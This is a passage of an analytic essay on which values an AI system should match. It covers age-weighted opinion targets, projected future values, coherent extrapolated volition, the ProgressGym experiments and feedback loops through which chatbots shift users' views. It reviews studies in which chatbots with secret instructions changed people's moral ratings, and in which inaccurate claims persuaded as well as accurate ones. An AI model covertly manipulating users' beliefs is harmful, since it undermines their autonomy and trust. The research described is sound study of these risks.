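Angell accepts Christiano's idea of a common world but thinks it implies equal stakes only if all voters live with a decision for the same length of time. Some will die before the next election. Decisions also narrow the options of later governments, as Brexit did, so a voter with fifty years left has more at stake in today's election than one with ten. Age is only a rough proxy for the years a voter has left, and Angell argues only for a presumption in favour of younger voters.

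For an AI system, the argument depends on how long the system's values affect people. If developers replace a model after five years and it has no lasting influence, 30-year-olds and 70-year-olds are both exposed for the full five years, and the argument supports equal weights. The model's influence could last longer, for example if developers train later models on its answers. The table counts only the years in which each group is both alive and exposed.

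| Influence of the model lasts | Years of exposure at 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 | Target (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years or less | Equal for all groups | 44 |
| 25 years | 25, 25, 25, 20, 10 | 45.3 |
| 50 years | 50, 40, 30, 20, 10 | 46.7 |

Angell's argument can't justify a target based on the youngest group alone, because the 40-year-olds will live with the results for four fifths as long as the 30-year-olds. Someone who chooses 52 per cent needs another reason, usually that the young show where the country is heading. On the present trend, the average would reach 52 per cent in about 13 years.

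Another argument for giving more weight to the young is that everyone should count equally, and surveys of adults leave out children. Van Parijs discusses plans to give parents a vote for each child, which would have enlarged the American electorate by about a third in 2000. Stephanopoulos (2025), a legal scholar, objects that American parents are much more conservative than their children and would often vote against the children's wishes. He would give the children's votes to young adults, whose politics are closer to the children's. If the invented country has one child for every three adults, assigning the children's share to the 30-year-olds raises the target from 44 to 46 per cent. Assigning it to the 40-year-olds, as likely parents, raises it to 45. The argument works only on questions where children have views and young adults share them, and young children may have no views on a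 subject like divorce law.

### Do the young look further ahead?

Van Parijs's case depends on younger voters caring more than older voters about the distant future. Tyler John's *Empowering Future People by Empowering the Young?* reviews the evidence and finds no consistent link between age and concern for the future. Economists have often measured how much less people value a reward if they have to wait for it. Some of these studies found that older people discounted the future more than younger people did, about as many found the opposite, and others found no difference.

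Votes are a more direct test. An analysis of 305 Swiss referendums by Gabriel Ahlfeldt and colleagues found that 20-year-olds were 10 per cent more likely than 80-year-olds to vote for environmental protection. But most of the generational conflicts were over matters such as school spending or unemployment benefits, where people may simply vote for what they need at their stage of life. In another study, 1,213 Americans considered a pension reform that would impose costs now to avoid larger ones later. Age had no visible effect on their choices. People who opposed the reform mostly doubted that it would work or that future politicians would stick to it.

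Van Parijs saw a further difficulty, which is that old people may judge the interests of remote generations more impartially. They have little to lose from a bad long-term policy, but they also have little to gain from today's way of life. In a 1990 Swiss referendum, 64 per cent of voters under 30 supported abandoning nuclear power, compared with 32 per cent of those in their fifties and 46 per cent of those over 60.

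Many questions that people put to a chatbot don't depend on foresight. A 30-year-old's opinion of divorce doesn't show more concern for the year 2100 than a 70-year-old's. On such questions, a developer may be tempted to give the young more weight simply because he or she agrees with them. The Week's *When should a young person's vote count for more* (2024) cites a calculation that age-weighted votes would have reversed the Brexit referendum, but warns against giving young people more power in order to obtain a particular result. Developers can check their motive by imagining the ages reversed. If 36 per cent of the 30-year-olds and 52 per cent of the 70-year-olds accepted divorce, with the other groups in between, weighting by years left would lower the target from 44 to 41.3 per cent. A developer who would drop the weights in that case had chosen them for the result, not because young people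 have longer futures.

### Fairness over a whole life

Weighting people in proportion to their years left gives the 30-year-olds a third of the total influence and the 70-year-olds a fifteenth. John reports the philosopher William MacAskill's reply that this treats people equally over their whole lives, because everyone has the extra weight while young. In the divorce table, a person's age group has 33.3 per cent of the influence when they are 30, then 26.7, 20, 13.3 and 6.7 per cent over the next four decades. These shares add up to 100, the same total as 20 per cent in each of the five decades.

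With equal votes, by contrast, people who live longer have more influence in total. Angell suggests giving everyone the same lifetime amount. Someone who will live through five elections would get the five shares above, while someone who will live through four would get 40, 30, 20 and 10. In practice, nobody knows how many elections a person will see, and using group averages would put groups with shorter lives at a disadvantage. Van Parijs noted that white American men had 50 years left to live at the age of 24, but black men only at 16, so black men would never have had three votes at any voting age. He called this unacceptable and concluded that any weights should depend on age alone.

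The whole-life argument also leaves out people who are already old when the rule begins. When today's 70-year-olds were 30, no AI system gave their views extra weight. The table shows the total influence each group would still have if the rule started in 2020 and the five groups stayed equal in size.

| Age in 2020 | Equal weights | Weights by years left | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 | 100 | None |
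| 40 | 80 | 66.7 | One sixth |
| 50 | 60 | 40 | One third |
| 60 | 40 | 20 | Half |
| 70 | 20 | 6.7 | Two thirds |

An article in the Canadian magazine Policy Options argues that rules based on age don't discriminate against the old, because everyone eventually becomes old, provided that the change is "grandfathered in correctly". That is difficult here because the shares of weight always add up to 100%, so whatever the young gain, older people lose. A slow start would spread the loss, but it would also delay the extra weight for the young. The rule must then last about forty years for people who gain from it when young to lose from it when old. If a developer changes its method after five years, those who were young during that time keep the advantage, and those who were old never get anything in return.

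Gosseries (2022), in *Should Old Age Votes be Granted Less Weight?*, examines two arguments for age-adjusted votes and finds neither conclusive. According to Angell, Gosseries also thinks such weights threaten old people's self-respect. Angell answers that equal votes may hurt the self-respect of the young, who have more at stake, and that governments could explain that a smaller vote doesn't mean a lower moral status. Nobody seems to have measured either effect. John adds that older people have more informal power, such as wealth and connections, so extra votes for the young might make power more equal overall. The same argument could apply to an AI's value target, but the developer would have to show that older people's views already have too much influence on the model. The available tests give no clear sign of this, and in the United States and China some older AI models were closer to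 young adults.

People's stakes also differ for reasons other than age. Angell mentions poverty, because poor people depend more on public services and are less able to buy a replacement. A developer who weights people by how much a chatbot affects them would have to consider those who rely on it for legal or medical advice because they can't afford a professional. Weighting by age alone is convenient because surveys record age, but it doesn't follow from the principle of weighting people by their stakes.

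An AI developer can give older people's values less weight without majority support, which a change to voting rules would need. Van Parijs quotes the sociologist Claus Offe's dilemma for anyone who wants new voting rules to bring about certain policies. If most voters want those policies, the new rules are unnecessary, and if they don't, the new rules won't pass. Van Parijs thinks there are ways around this, since people may support a reform for different reasons or want to bind themselves for the future. An AI developer can cut the weight given to everyone over 60 without telling them, so the objection from legitimacy is stronger in this respect for AI than for votes.

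### When the young change as they age

Van Parijs describes giving people votes in proportion to their remaining years as giving them proxy votes for their future selves. A 30-year-old would then cast most of these votes on behalf of the person they will be at 45 or 75. Whether that older person would agree with the 30-year-old depends on why young and old people's values differ.

The table shows this calculation for the three accounts of the divorce example. It assumes that period effects stop changing after 2020, so people's views change only if ageing changes them. The third row replaces each group's present view with its average view over its remaining years.

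| Target (%) | No age effect | No cohort effect | No period effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults equally, present views | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| By years left, present views | 46.7 | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| By years left, views over those years | 46.7 | 39.3 | 50.3 |
| The youngest group when it reaches 70 | 52 | 36 | 60 |

If an AI matches people's present views, its target is the same whatever explains the differences between generations. This holds if all adults count equally, and also if the young get more weight because they will live with the results longest, as long as their present views are taken at face value.

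The young can speak for their future selves, or for the country's future, only if they stay more accepting than today's old people as they age. Without a cohort effect they won't, because today's 30-year-olds will think at 70 what today's 70-year-olds think now. Counting people's views over the years they have left then gives 39.3 per cent, which is below the present average, so the argument from long futures would favour the views of the old. On the whole-life defence, each person gets the same total weight, but if people simply become less accepting with age, the rule permanently favours what they think at 30 over what they think at 70. That defence also needs a reason to think people are better judges when they are younger.

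If all the trends continue instead, the third row is 50.3 under every account. A developer who relies on young people's views without knowing which account is true is assuming that the trends will continue.

American data show that this bet can succeed or fail. A target based on young adults in the 1970s would have kept matching that generation's later views on sex before marriage, but not its later views on same-sex relations. According to Hout's figures, people born in 1954 were more accepting of same-sex relations in their sixties than young adults were in 1990.

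### Disagreement among the young

Giving more weight to the young treats them as though they shared a view. In the invented country, 52 per cent of the 30-year-olds accept divorce and 48 per cent don't. Two 30-year-olds picked at random give the same answer 50 per cent of the time, while a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old do so 49 per cent of the time. Age accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation in people's answers. The gap between the age groups matters for predicting the average, but it is of very little use for predicting what a particular young person thinks. Mannheim's two German youth groups are a real example of a division among the young.

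This matters most for a model that gives everyone the majority's answer. Matched to the 30-year-olds, it would tell every user that divorce is acceptable, although 56 per cent of adults disagree, as do 48 per cent of the young people whose interests were the reason for the change. If the model instead gave each answer in proportion to the share of people who hold it, matching the 30-year-olds would reduce the share of "no" answers from 56 per cent to 48. Both approaches give less weight to the view of young people who reject divorce, even though their futures are as long as those of the young people who accept it.

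A developer could also use age to decide when a model should give a single answer. Van Parijs mentions a rule under which a law with long-term consequences would need a majority among younger voters as well as a majority overall. Under an adapted version, a model could present a view as the country's only if most people in every age group share it. "Divorce is unacceptable" would have a majority among the 40-, 50-, 60- and 70-year-olds but not among the 30-year-olds, so the model would have to describe both sides. This would give each age group a veto over such claims without requiring any group's answers to count for less than another's.

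## Should an AI aim at a society's projected future values?

A developer who favours young people's values only because they seem to show where the country is heading could use a forecast for the whole country instead. In the divorce example, the target would be 56 per cent, the average for 2040 if every trend continues, rather than the 2020 average of 44 per cent.

People's views can move in one direction over time even if learning more would move them in the other, so the claim that people will know better by 2040 is not enough to justify aiming at their projected values. Suppose that, of every 100 adults in 2020, 6 reject divorce only because they wrongly think it leaves women without a home, and 10 accept it only because they wrongly think children hardly notice. If everyone learned the truth, acceptance would fall from 44 to 40 per cent, although the projection for 2040 is 56 per cent.

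### What people would want if they knew more

The best-known proposal for matching better-informed values is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asks what goal to give a future machine far more intelligent than any person. He starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is box A, but his *volition* is box B.

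*Coherent extrapolated volition* applies the same idea to all of humankind. It is what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together. The wish to be a better person matters because people deceive themselves. Suppose Fred plans to kill Steve because he hates him, but says it is because Steve is dangerous. Fred also believes hatred never justifies killing, so Yudkowsky does not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

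The machine would act only where these improved wishes agree, though a strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. If the wishes are too unpredictable, the machine should stop or call a programmer. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may not want anything coherent.

Yudkowsky described a machine that would model each person's mind in detail and work out what that person would think after gaining new knowledge, reflecting for a year or growing up for another fifty years. He distinguished this from finding and extending trends in human values when a reader asked whether he meant the latter.

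A survey trend alone is not evidence that people would adopt the newer values if they were better informed, because it doesn't follow the same people or record their reasons. In the country where acceptance of unmarried couples rose from 30 to 40 per cent through cohort replacement alone, nobody learned anything that changed their mind, so the rise is not evidence of what the people who died would have thought with better information. Change within cohorts is better evidence, but it could also result from ageing, fashion or a recession.

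Nobody knows how to carry out Yudkowsky's proposal. He wrote that anyone who tried to do it with ordinary programming would find the task "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless". The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* page lists this as one of two main problems, the other being that human values may not converge. According to the page, Yudkowsky considered his essay obsolete almost as soon as he had published it, because it mixed up a way of asking what future people want with a description of a pleasant future. Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a report with the same main title, keeps the basic idea and restates it as building a system that discovers which goals people would want on reflection, instead of programming a moral theory into it.

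For a question like divorce, a researcher could give a random sample of adults the relevant facts and a few days to discuss them, then ask the survey question again. This would estimate informed opinion today without a forecast.

### Reasons to look ahead

The practical argument for using a forecast is that an AI system may stay in use after its survey data is out of date. If a developer matched a chatbot to the 2020 average and people used it unchanged until 2040, it would be 12 points behind the country by the end and 6 points behind on average. A chatbot matched to the 2030 forecast of 50 per cent would be at most 6 points off, and 3 points off on average. The aim here is only to match the people using the system at the time, and developers who update their target every few years hardly need a forecast for that.

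A more ambitious argument for aiming ahead of the values of an AI's current users is that today's majority may be wrong. Yudkowsky points out that people still alive in 2004 could remember when black Americans had to ride in the back of the bus, and asks whether we will look like barbarians to people a few years from now. If so, a chatbot that matches our values perfectly will share our mistakes, and updating it won't help while the majority is still mistaken.

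Others worry that a fixed target could hold back moral change. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind built a mathematical model of how norms evolve when people use AI frequently. They warn of *value lock-in*, in which a society gets stuck with its present values, and found the risk to be prominent when alignment does not adapt. *The Specification Trap* (2025) questions whether retraining on newer preferences is enough, since current methods only replace one "dead snapshot" with a fresher one. A forecast is also a snapshot, so a developer who aims at the values projected for 2040 and then stops updating would still lock in a fixed set of values, based on a projection that may be wrong.

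### Training on nine centuries of text

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, made an early attempt to build AI that anticipates moral change. Their *progress alignment* methods learn from history how morals have improved and apply this to AI systems.

There are no opinion surveys from the Middle Ages, so the researchers used language models to stand in for past populations. They collected texts written between 1221 and 2022 and further trained two sizes of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, on each century's texts. This produced 18 models, two per century. They used each model's answers to 5,104 questions to score it on 19 scales of moral rules, values and world views. One question asks whether it is more important to be a team player than to express oneself. In another, a student who has missed an assignment can accept the situation or invent a family tragedy.

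The researchers then took an AI through the centuries in order, and at each step it learned from the preferences of that century's model. They set three tasks:

- **Following.** The AI should match the values of the current century.
- **Predicting.** The AI should come close to the values of later centuries.
- **Coevolving.** The AI's answers also help to train the simulated people, who should end up close to the values of later centuries.

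The score for the second and third tasks gives more weight to later centuries. For each century, it takes the highest similarity in that century or any later one, then adds these up. Suppose there were only three centuries, and a similarity of 1 meant identical values. An AI with similarities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 gets 0.9 three times, or 2.7 in total. An AI with the same similarities in reverse order gets 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, or 2.0.

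The simplest method retrains the AI on each century's preferences as they arrive. Another extends the trend in those preferences. If one century's model prefers answer Y to answer X and the next century's model prefers X, the researchers score the two preferences −1 and +1. A straight line through these points reaches +3 one century later, so the AI trains on the preference for X three times. If both centuries prefer X, the line stays at +1. The method therefore gives extra weight to preferences that have just changed.

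A third method fits a curve to the last three centuries' preferences and extends it two centuries ahead. Suppose a preference for X is scored as 1 and a preference for Y as −1. If three successive centuries preferred Y, then X, then X again, the curve bends back and reaches −5, so the AI would learn to prefer Y even though the two most recent centuries preferred X.

The researchers combined each method with two standard training techniques. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to score answers, and the AI is trained to give answers that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the second model. The table shows the better of two versions of each combination, and higher scores are better.

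| Method | Following, RLHF | Following, DPO | Predicting, RLHF | Predicting, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the current century | 4.3 | 7.0 | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| Straight line, one century ahead | 6.2 | 6.9 | 27.2 | 31.3 |
| Curve, two centuries ahead | 6.8 | 6.7 | 29.5 | 30.1 |

Extending the trend helped with RLHF, but the best prediction score came from matching the present with DPO. The choice of training technique made more difference than the choice between these two approaches. On the coevolving task, extending the trend along a curve scored slightly higher than matching the current century (39.0 against 38.6). With RLHF, both methods of extending the trend failed to finish that task because training damaged the models' ability to follow instructions.

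Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory. They also found that some basic moral attitudes stayed much the same in the models of all nine centuries, so forecasting them would add little. This stability may reflect the models more than history. All the models started from a modern language model, and the researchers acknowledge that their ability to reflect historical trends is limited. Almost all the text is in English, and more than two thirds of it by length comes from a collection of legal documents.

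A deeper problem, according to the researchers, is that extending a trend can also strengthen a moral idea people already have but cannot supply a new one. They suspect that new ideas have been a main force in moral progress. They suggest that AI systems could help with moral philosophy instead.

In later work, the project's leader studied how AI influences people rather than how to forecast values. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models that learn from their users and then influence them could entrench existing beliefs.

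### When the forecast points the wrong way

ProgressGym describes its approach as strictly value-neutral, because it makes no assumption about the direction of progress. But a score that rewards closeness to the values of later centuries treats whatever came later as better, so it would reward cruelty over a period in which people became crueller.

The prediction that 56 per cent of people will accept divorce doesn't show that divorce is acceptable. If the forecast were 30 per cent, few people who approve of divorce today would conclude that they were wrong. Calling a change progress requires a moral standard, which survey data can't provide. *Vindicating Moral Progress* (2021), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, discusses which standard that should be.

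Aiming at a society's current average values leaves the same gap between what people think and what is right. But those values also represent people who hold them now, which is a separate reason to aim at them. Someone who prefers the views of 2040 has to argue that those views are better, or that the people of 2040 have a claim on a system built today.

American views of same-sex relations show how aiming at projected values can go wrong. According to Hout's figures, disapproval grew within cohorts during the 1970s and 1980s. A developer who extended that trend in 1990 would have given a chatbot a more disapproving target than the public's actual views. Most people who want AI to be ahead of its time would reject that target, and it would also have been a bad forecast, because Americans became much more accepting after 1990.

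Better forecasting would have prevented that mistake, but it wouldn't help when a forecast is accurate and unwelcome. Americans' trust in one another fell between 1972 and 2018, and Fosse attributes most of the fall to generational replacement. If this continues, a chatbot matched to the projected population will be more likely to say that most people can't be trusted. The chatbot might be right about future Americans, but probably few Americans today would call this progress.

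Supporters of a projected target could use forecasts only for the trends they approve of. But they would then be choosing the target by their own moral judgement, and the forecast would add little except the impression that history is on their side. They could instead set limits that apply whatever the forecast. *Position* (2026), a workshop paper, proposes that an AI should always meet a fixed minimum of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and adapt to local values only above that minimum. It argues that people would want this of an AI on reflection, an argument closer to Yudkowsky's approach than to a forecast. But laws can be unjust, and an AI that obeyed the law in a society with slavery would still have returned people who escaped.

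### Consent and the power of the forecaster

People in 2020 have not agreed to an AI that expresses the views of 2040. They haven't agreed to one that expresses the average views of their own time either, but they can at least recognise those views as a description of themselves. Iason Gabriel, in his 2020 article *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argued that the main task is to find fair principles for AI that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, not to identify the true moral theory. By that standard, people who disagree with a projected target need a reason to accept it as fair, even if it is accurate or morally better.

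Yudkowsky proposes a similar limit in his essay for people who help one another. A friend shouldn't act on a guess about what Fred would want unless Fred would readily agree with it. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his answer. In the invented country, this rule would allow a chatbot to correct the mistake about women losing their homes, but not to treat a 70-year-old's settled objection to divorce as something they would eventually get over.

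Yudkowsky asks whether the past should "have a veto over the future." He imagines Americans from 1800 looking at the country in 2000. Some would be horrified by the end of slavery, and even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage. The moral case for aiming at future values is therefore strongest when present people would refuse consent. Future people can't consent to today's targets either, but they can choose their own later, as long as today's systems haven't made this harder.

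Aiming at projected values also gives power to whoever makes the forecast. In the divorce example, any figure from 44 to 56 per cent fits the surveys, depending on which trends continue. Someone who wanted a more accepting chatbot could pick 56 and call it a neutral prediction, and nobody could check the figure until 2040. The current average is harder to manipulate in this way, because other researchers can repeat the survey. A widely used AI might also help make the forecast it was matched to come true.

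In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell, two philosophers who study how morality evolved, say they have avoided any suggestion that an elite should take it upon itself to guide humanity towards moral progress, and that history offers many examples of the danger. They still think it would be a mistake to stop studying how progress happens. If an AI aimed at projected future values, independent forecasters and published assumptions would reduce this risk, but someone would still decide how far ahead to look.

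Yudkowsky suggests testing such choices by imagining terrorists who are programming a superintelligence and sincerely want to avoid a terrible mistake. He asks what advice he would give them, then follows it himself. A developer with liberal views could ask whether a conservative rival should be free to match an AI to a forecast in a country where the young are becoming more conservative. If the answer is no, the developer is relying on a preference for the results of their own forecast rather than a general rule in favour of forecasts.

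### Does it matter why people's views change?

A trend could be evidence that a view is right if people were moving towards it because they had learned something. *Testing Moral Progress*, a blog post by the economist Robin Hanson, quotes an argument of this kind by the philosopher Michael Huemer. According to Huemer, moral change has gone in the same direction for centuries, has affected nearly all societies and fits a single coherent ethical outlook. He thinks the best explanation is that people are gradually discovering moral truths.

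Hanson replies that, if so, moral beliefs should change at about the rate at which people gain relevant information. Some values change far too fast for that. West Germany's postmaterialism index, for example, jumped within a few years in the 1980s, and Germans can hardly have learned that much about free speech in that time. Huemer's argument is about change over centuries, so it offers little support for a forecast for the ten or twenty years an AI system might be in use.

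A forecast of a society's values can be a reason to adopt a view early if it includes the cause of the change. If someone knows that good evidence will change her mind next year, she already has a reason to change it now. She has no such reason if she expects a hypnotist to change it. A forecast of percentages alone can't provide such a reason. If we knew only that acceptance of divorce would rise from 44 to 56 per cent by 2040, we wouldn't know whether the cause would be argument, hardship or the deaths of people who disagreed.

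People may change their minds because they hear better reasons. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams has argued that moral progress in belief often consists of understanding more deeply the moral ideas people already have. For example, a man who thinks nobody should have to live with violence may come to see that a ban on divorce forces some people to do so. His principle is the same, but he now applies it to a case he had overlooked. This is close to what Yudkowsky means by knowing more, and people who still disagree can examine the reasoning. But philosophers dispute how far moral reasoning has caused the great historical changes, so a forecaster can't assume it caused a particular trend.

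**Hardship.** Buchanan and Powell think that people extend moral concern to outsiders more readily when they feel safe. *Evolution and the Possibility of Moral Progress*, a part of their book, describes how scarcity and violent conflict push morality towards excluding others. Political leaders can have the same effect by persuading people that they are under threat, for instance by blaming social problems on outsiders they portray as dangerous. The Freedom Center's summary of the book, *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, emphasises that on this theory moral progress is fragile and not inevitable. A forecast made during a crisis may thus project people's fear into the future. In Tormos's data, the postmaterialism index for all adults fell from −29 in 1973 to −35 in 1981, during an economic crisis. Extending that trend in a straight line would have predicted about −48 for 1999, but the actual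 figure was −12.

Hardship can change people's values by teaching them something, so not every change it causes should be discounted. Someone who loses a job, for example, may learn how little unemployment benefit pays. And if tolerance depends on feeling safe, prosperity causes tolerant views in much the same way that scarcity causes intolerant ones. A supporter of tolerance who discounts only the effects of scarcity therefore needs a further argument, such as that fear makes people worse at judging others. That argument is plausible for the book's examples, in which leaders mislead people about a threat.

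Under the trend in the divorce table, cohort replacement contributes 8 of the 12 points of change between 2020 and 2040. People aged 60 and 70 in 2020 will have left the population by 2040, so a target for that year gives their views no weight, although they make up two fifths of the adults who could use the AI at its release. Such a target goes further than most of the age-weighted rules for present adults. It also gives two fifths of the weight to people who were not yet adults in 2020.

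The deaths of some opponents of divorce don't weaken the case against it, though their successors may have better reasons for their views. Mannheim's newcomers may notice a wrong that their grandparents had got used to, but they may also overlook a danger that their grandparents remembered. One has to look at the reasons, because the replacement of one generation by another doesn't show which was right.

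Buchanan and Powell argue that there is more than one basic type of moral progress, and they distrust accounts that fix its content in advance, because people make mistakes about what morality requires. That counts against building a particular forecast of society's values in 2040 into an AI, but the AI could still discuss arguments that might change people's minds. If a developer expects such arguments to lead the country to accept divorce, the chatbot could present them, along with the best replies, to people who ask about divorce now.

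## Could AI systems change the values they are meant to match?

A chatbot that discusses divorce with millions of people may change how they answer the next survey. Developers who then fit a new version to those answers are partly matching the chatbot to its own influence, and this can happen again with each version.

### The loop in numbers

Suppose that without chatbots, acceptance of divorce in the invented country would keep rising by 6 points per decade in every age group. Suppose also that a chatbot moves each group's figure a tenth of the way towards the chatbot's own figure every decade, and that developers set a new target every ten years. The projected target is always a straight-line forecast for twenty years ahead.

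| Target | Chatbot's figure from 2020 | Average in 2030 | Chatbot's figure from 2030 | Average in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | | 50 | | 56 |
| Current average | 44 | 49.4 | 49.4 | 54.8 |
| Youngest group | 52 | 50.2 | 57.4 | 56.3 |
| Projected | 56 | 50.6 | 63.8 | 57.3 |

A chatbot that matches people's current average values slows change in those values. Updating the target doesn't solve the problem, because the new survey already reflects the slowdown. Today's models often resemble an older survey, so they could slow the change further. A chatbot that matches projected values speeds the change up, and the next forecast is steeper because it extends a trend that the chatbot helped to create.

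The young-cohort target hardly affects the average, but it leaves the 30-year-olds of 2030 at 57.4 per cent instead of 58, because the chatbot has spent ten years repeating what 30-year-olds thought in 2020. Under all three targets, the gap between the youngest and oldest shrinks from 16 points to 14.4 in the first decade.

A forecast can also come true because systems act on it. Suppose the average would stay at 44 per cent after 2020 without chatbots, but developers expect 56 per cent by 2040 and build that figure into their chatbots. If the chatbots have moved people a tenth of the way from 44 to 56 by 2030, the average that year is 45.2 per cent. If they have moved people half of the way, it is 50 per cent, which is what the straight line predicted. The forecasters would take the survey result as proof that they were right. To discover the mistake, they would need to compare users with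 similar people whom the chatbots had not influenced.

### Who uses chatbots, and which effect would appear

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed more than 5,000 American adults in February. The table shows the percentage of each age group that uses chatbots.

| Age | Ever, 2024 | Ever, 2026 | Daily, 2026 | For emotional support or advice, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 55 | 66 | 31 | 20 |
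| 30–49 | 41 | 61 | 34 | 13 |
| 50–64 | 25 | 42 | 19 | 4 |
| 65 and over | 12 | 23 | 7 | 2 |

If chatbots influenced people of all ages equally, they would produce a period effect, but at these rates of use their influence would be uneven. If using a chatbot raised users' acceptance of divorce by 3 points, the average would rise by 2 points among adults under 30 and by 0.7 among those aged 65 and over. If the younger adults kept this difference as they aged, it would become a cohort effect. An AI meant to match the values of young cohorts would then be matching the age group that chatbots had influenced most.

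However, chatbot use grew most between 2024 and 2026 among people aged 30 to 49, who are now about as likely as adults under 30 to use chatbots daily. The gap between the youngest and oldest groups stayed at 43 points.

Influence on children and teenagers would take longer to appear. If people mostly have settled dispositions, someone whose views were shaped by a chatbot at 14 would hold them for decades, but adult surveys would not include that person until 18. Researchers might find a cohort that departs from the earlier pattern, but its birth years alone would not show that chatbots were the cause, because the same people lived through the pandemic at an early age. A slow, steady influence would be even harder to detect, because it would add only a linear trend to the data.

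### How long the effect of a conversation lasts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

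The researchers contacted the participants again five to ten months later, and 2,782 people from these three experiments responded. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (margin of error 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of the human persuaders, who included champion debaters, had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, no longer distinguishable from zero. An earlier study of British adults, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained after one month. Together, these studies suggest that most of the effect of a single conversation fades within a year, but a little may last.

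Studies with shorter follow-ups have mixed results. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) found that one conversation with a chatbot changed partisans' attitudes, but the change did not last. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) followed 400 people and found that a moderate gain in intellectual humility was just as large two weeks later.

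Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied moral judgements directly in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. Fifty-three people, mostly of student age, used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed some of the cases with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their ratings. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and it was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and it was 4.7 two weeks later.

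The design leaves room for doubt about whether the chatbot caused the changes in ratings. The chatbot tried to lower ratings above the middle of the scale and raise those below it, but extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway when people answer again, because some were extreme by chance. The control cases started near the middle, so they could not show this effect. Teng and her co-authors say that further analyses ruled it out, but only 26 people were in the comparison that included strictness.

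In all these experiments, researchers designed the chatbot to change something about the user, but ordinary chatbots can influence people without such instructions. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) reports that the summaries of historical events chatbots write in response to simple questions can shift readers' social and political opinions. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports that this happened even when the information was accurate. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), some of the 1,506 participants were given a writing assistant that favoured one side on whether social media is good for society. The assistant affected both what people wrote and what they said in a survey afterwards.

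In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, participants who had reason to think a model was politically biased found it less persuasive and trusted chatbots slightly less. But knowing that a text comes from an AI may not make it less persuasive. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages moved support for policies by almost 10 points out of 100, and labelling them as AI-written did not significantly change the effect.

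Hackenburg and colleagues also found that conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and that inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. A shift in opinion after chatbots become popular is therefore not evidence that people have learned something true.

### Can the loop entrench opinions?

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu and colleagues model the whole loop mathematically, with a group of people and one AI estimating an unknown quantity. Each person makes measurements and tells the AI their current estimate, and the AI reports a combined estimate to everyone. People treat this report as independent evidence, although it contains their own earlier estimates. They therefore count the same evidence twice, become more confident, and pass this confidence back to the AI in the next round.

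The outcome depends on the product of three numbers: the number of people, how much the AI trusts each person and how much each person trusts the AI. A trust of 1 means giving the other's estimate the same weight as one's own, and 0.1 means giving it a tenth of that weight. If the product is above 1, the group becomes ever more certain of a false answer. With 100 people and a trust of 0.1 in both directions, the product is 1, so slightly more trust is enough to cause this lock-in.

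The model leaves out conversations between people, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that forces such as fact-checking could counteract the loop. The model also assumes that there is a correct answer to measure. On a question like divorce, a person's own experience might take the place of the measurements, but there is no agreed true value for judging whether the group has gone wrong.

They also simulated the loop with 100 artificial people who repeatedly consulted an authority that learned its views from them. The same small language model played all the parts. On four controversial questions from an internet forum, the group ended up near one extreme. The simulation shows how copies of a language model behave when told how much to trust another copy. Real people differ more from one another and have other sources of information.

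Their evidence from real users comes from WildChat, which collected 837,989 conversations with 167,062 users over a year on a website that gave access to ChatGPT. Qiu and colleagues measured the diversity of the concepts in users' messages, focusing on concepts related to morality, politics or religion. Over the year, this diversity fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo. On all three dates when a new version of a model replaced an old one, the trend turned downwards. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures pointed to lower diversity after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

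Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and don't know why the drops occurred. People may have used the new versions differently because they were better at certain tasks. People can also ask about fewer subjects without changing what they believe about any of them.

Studies of writing raise a similar concern. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, review evidence that language models reinforce dominant styles and marginalise other voices and ways of reasoning. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) reports an experiment in which Indian writers using an AI assistant described Indian festivals and food in more generic or exoticised ways. These results are about expression, and a person may write in a more Western style without adopting Western values.

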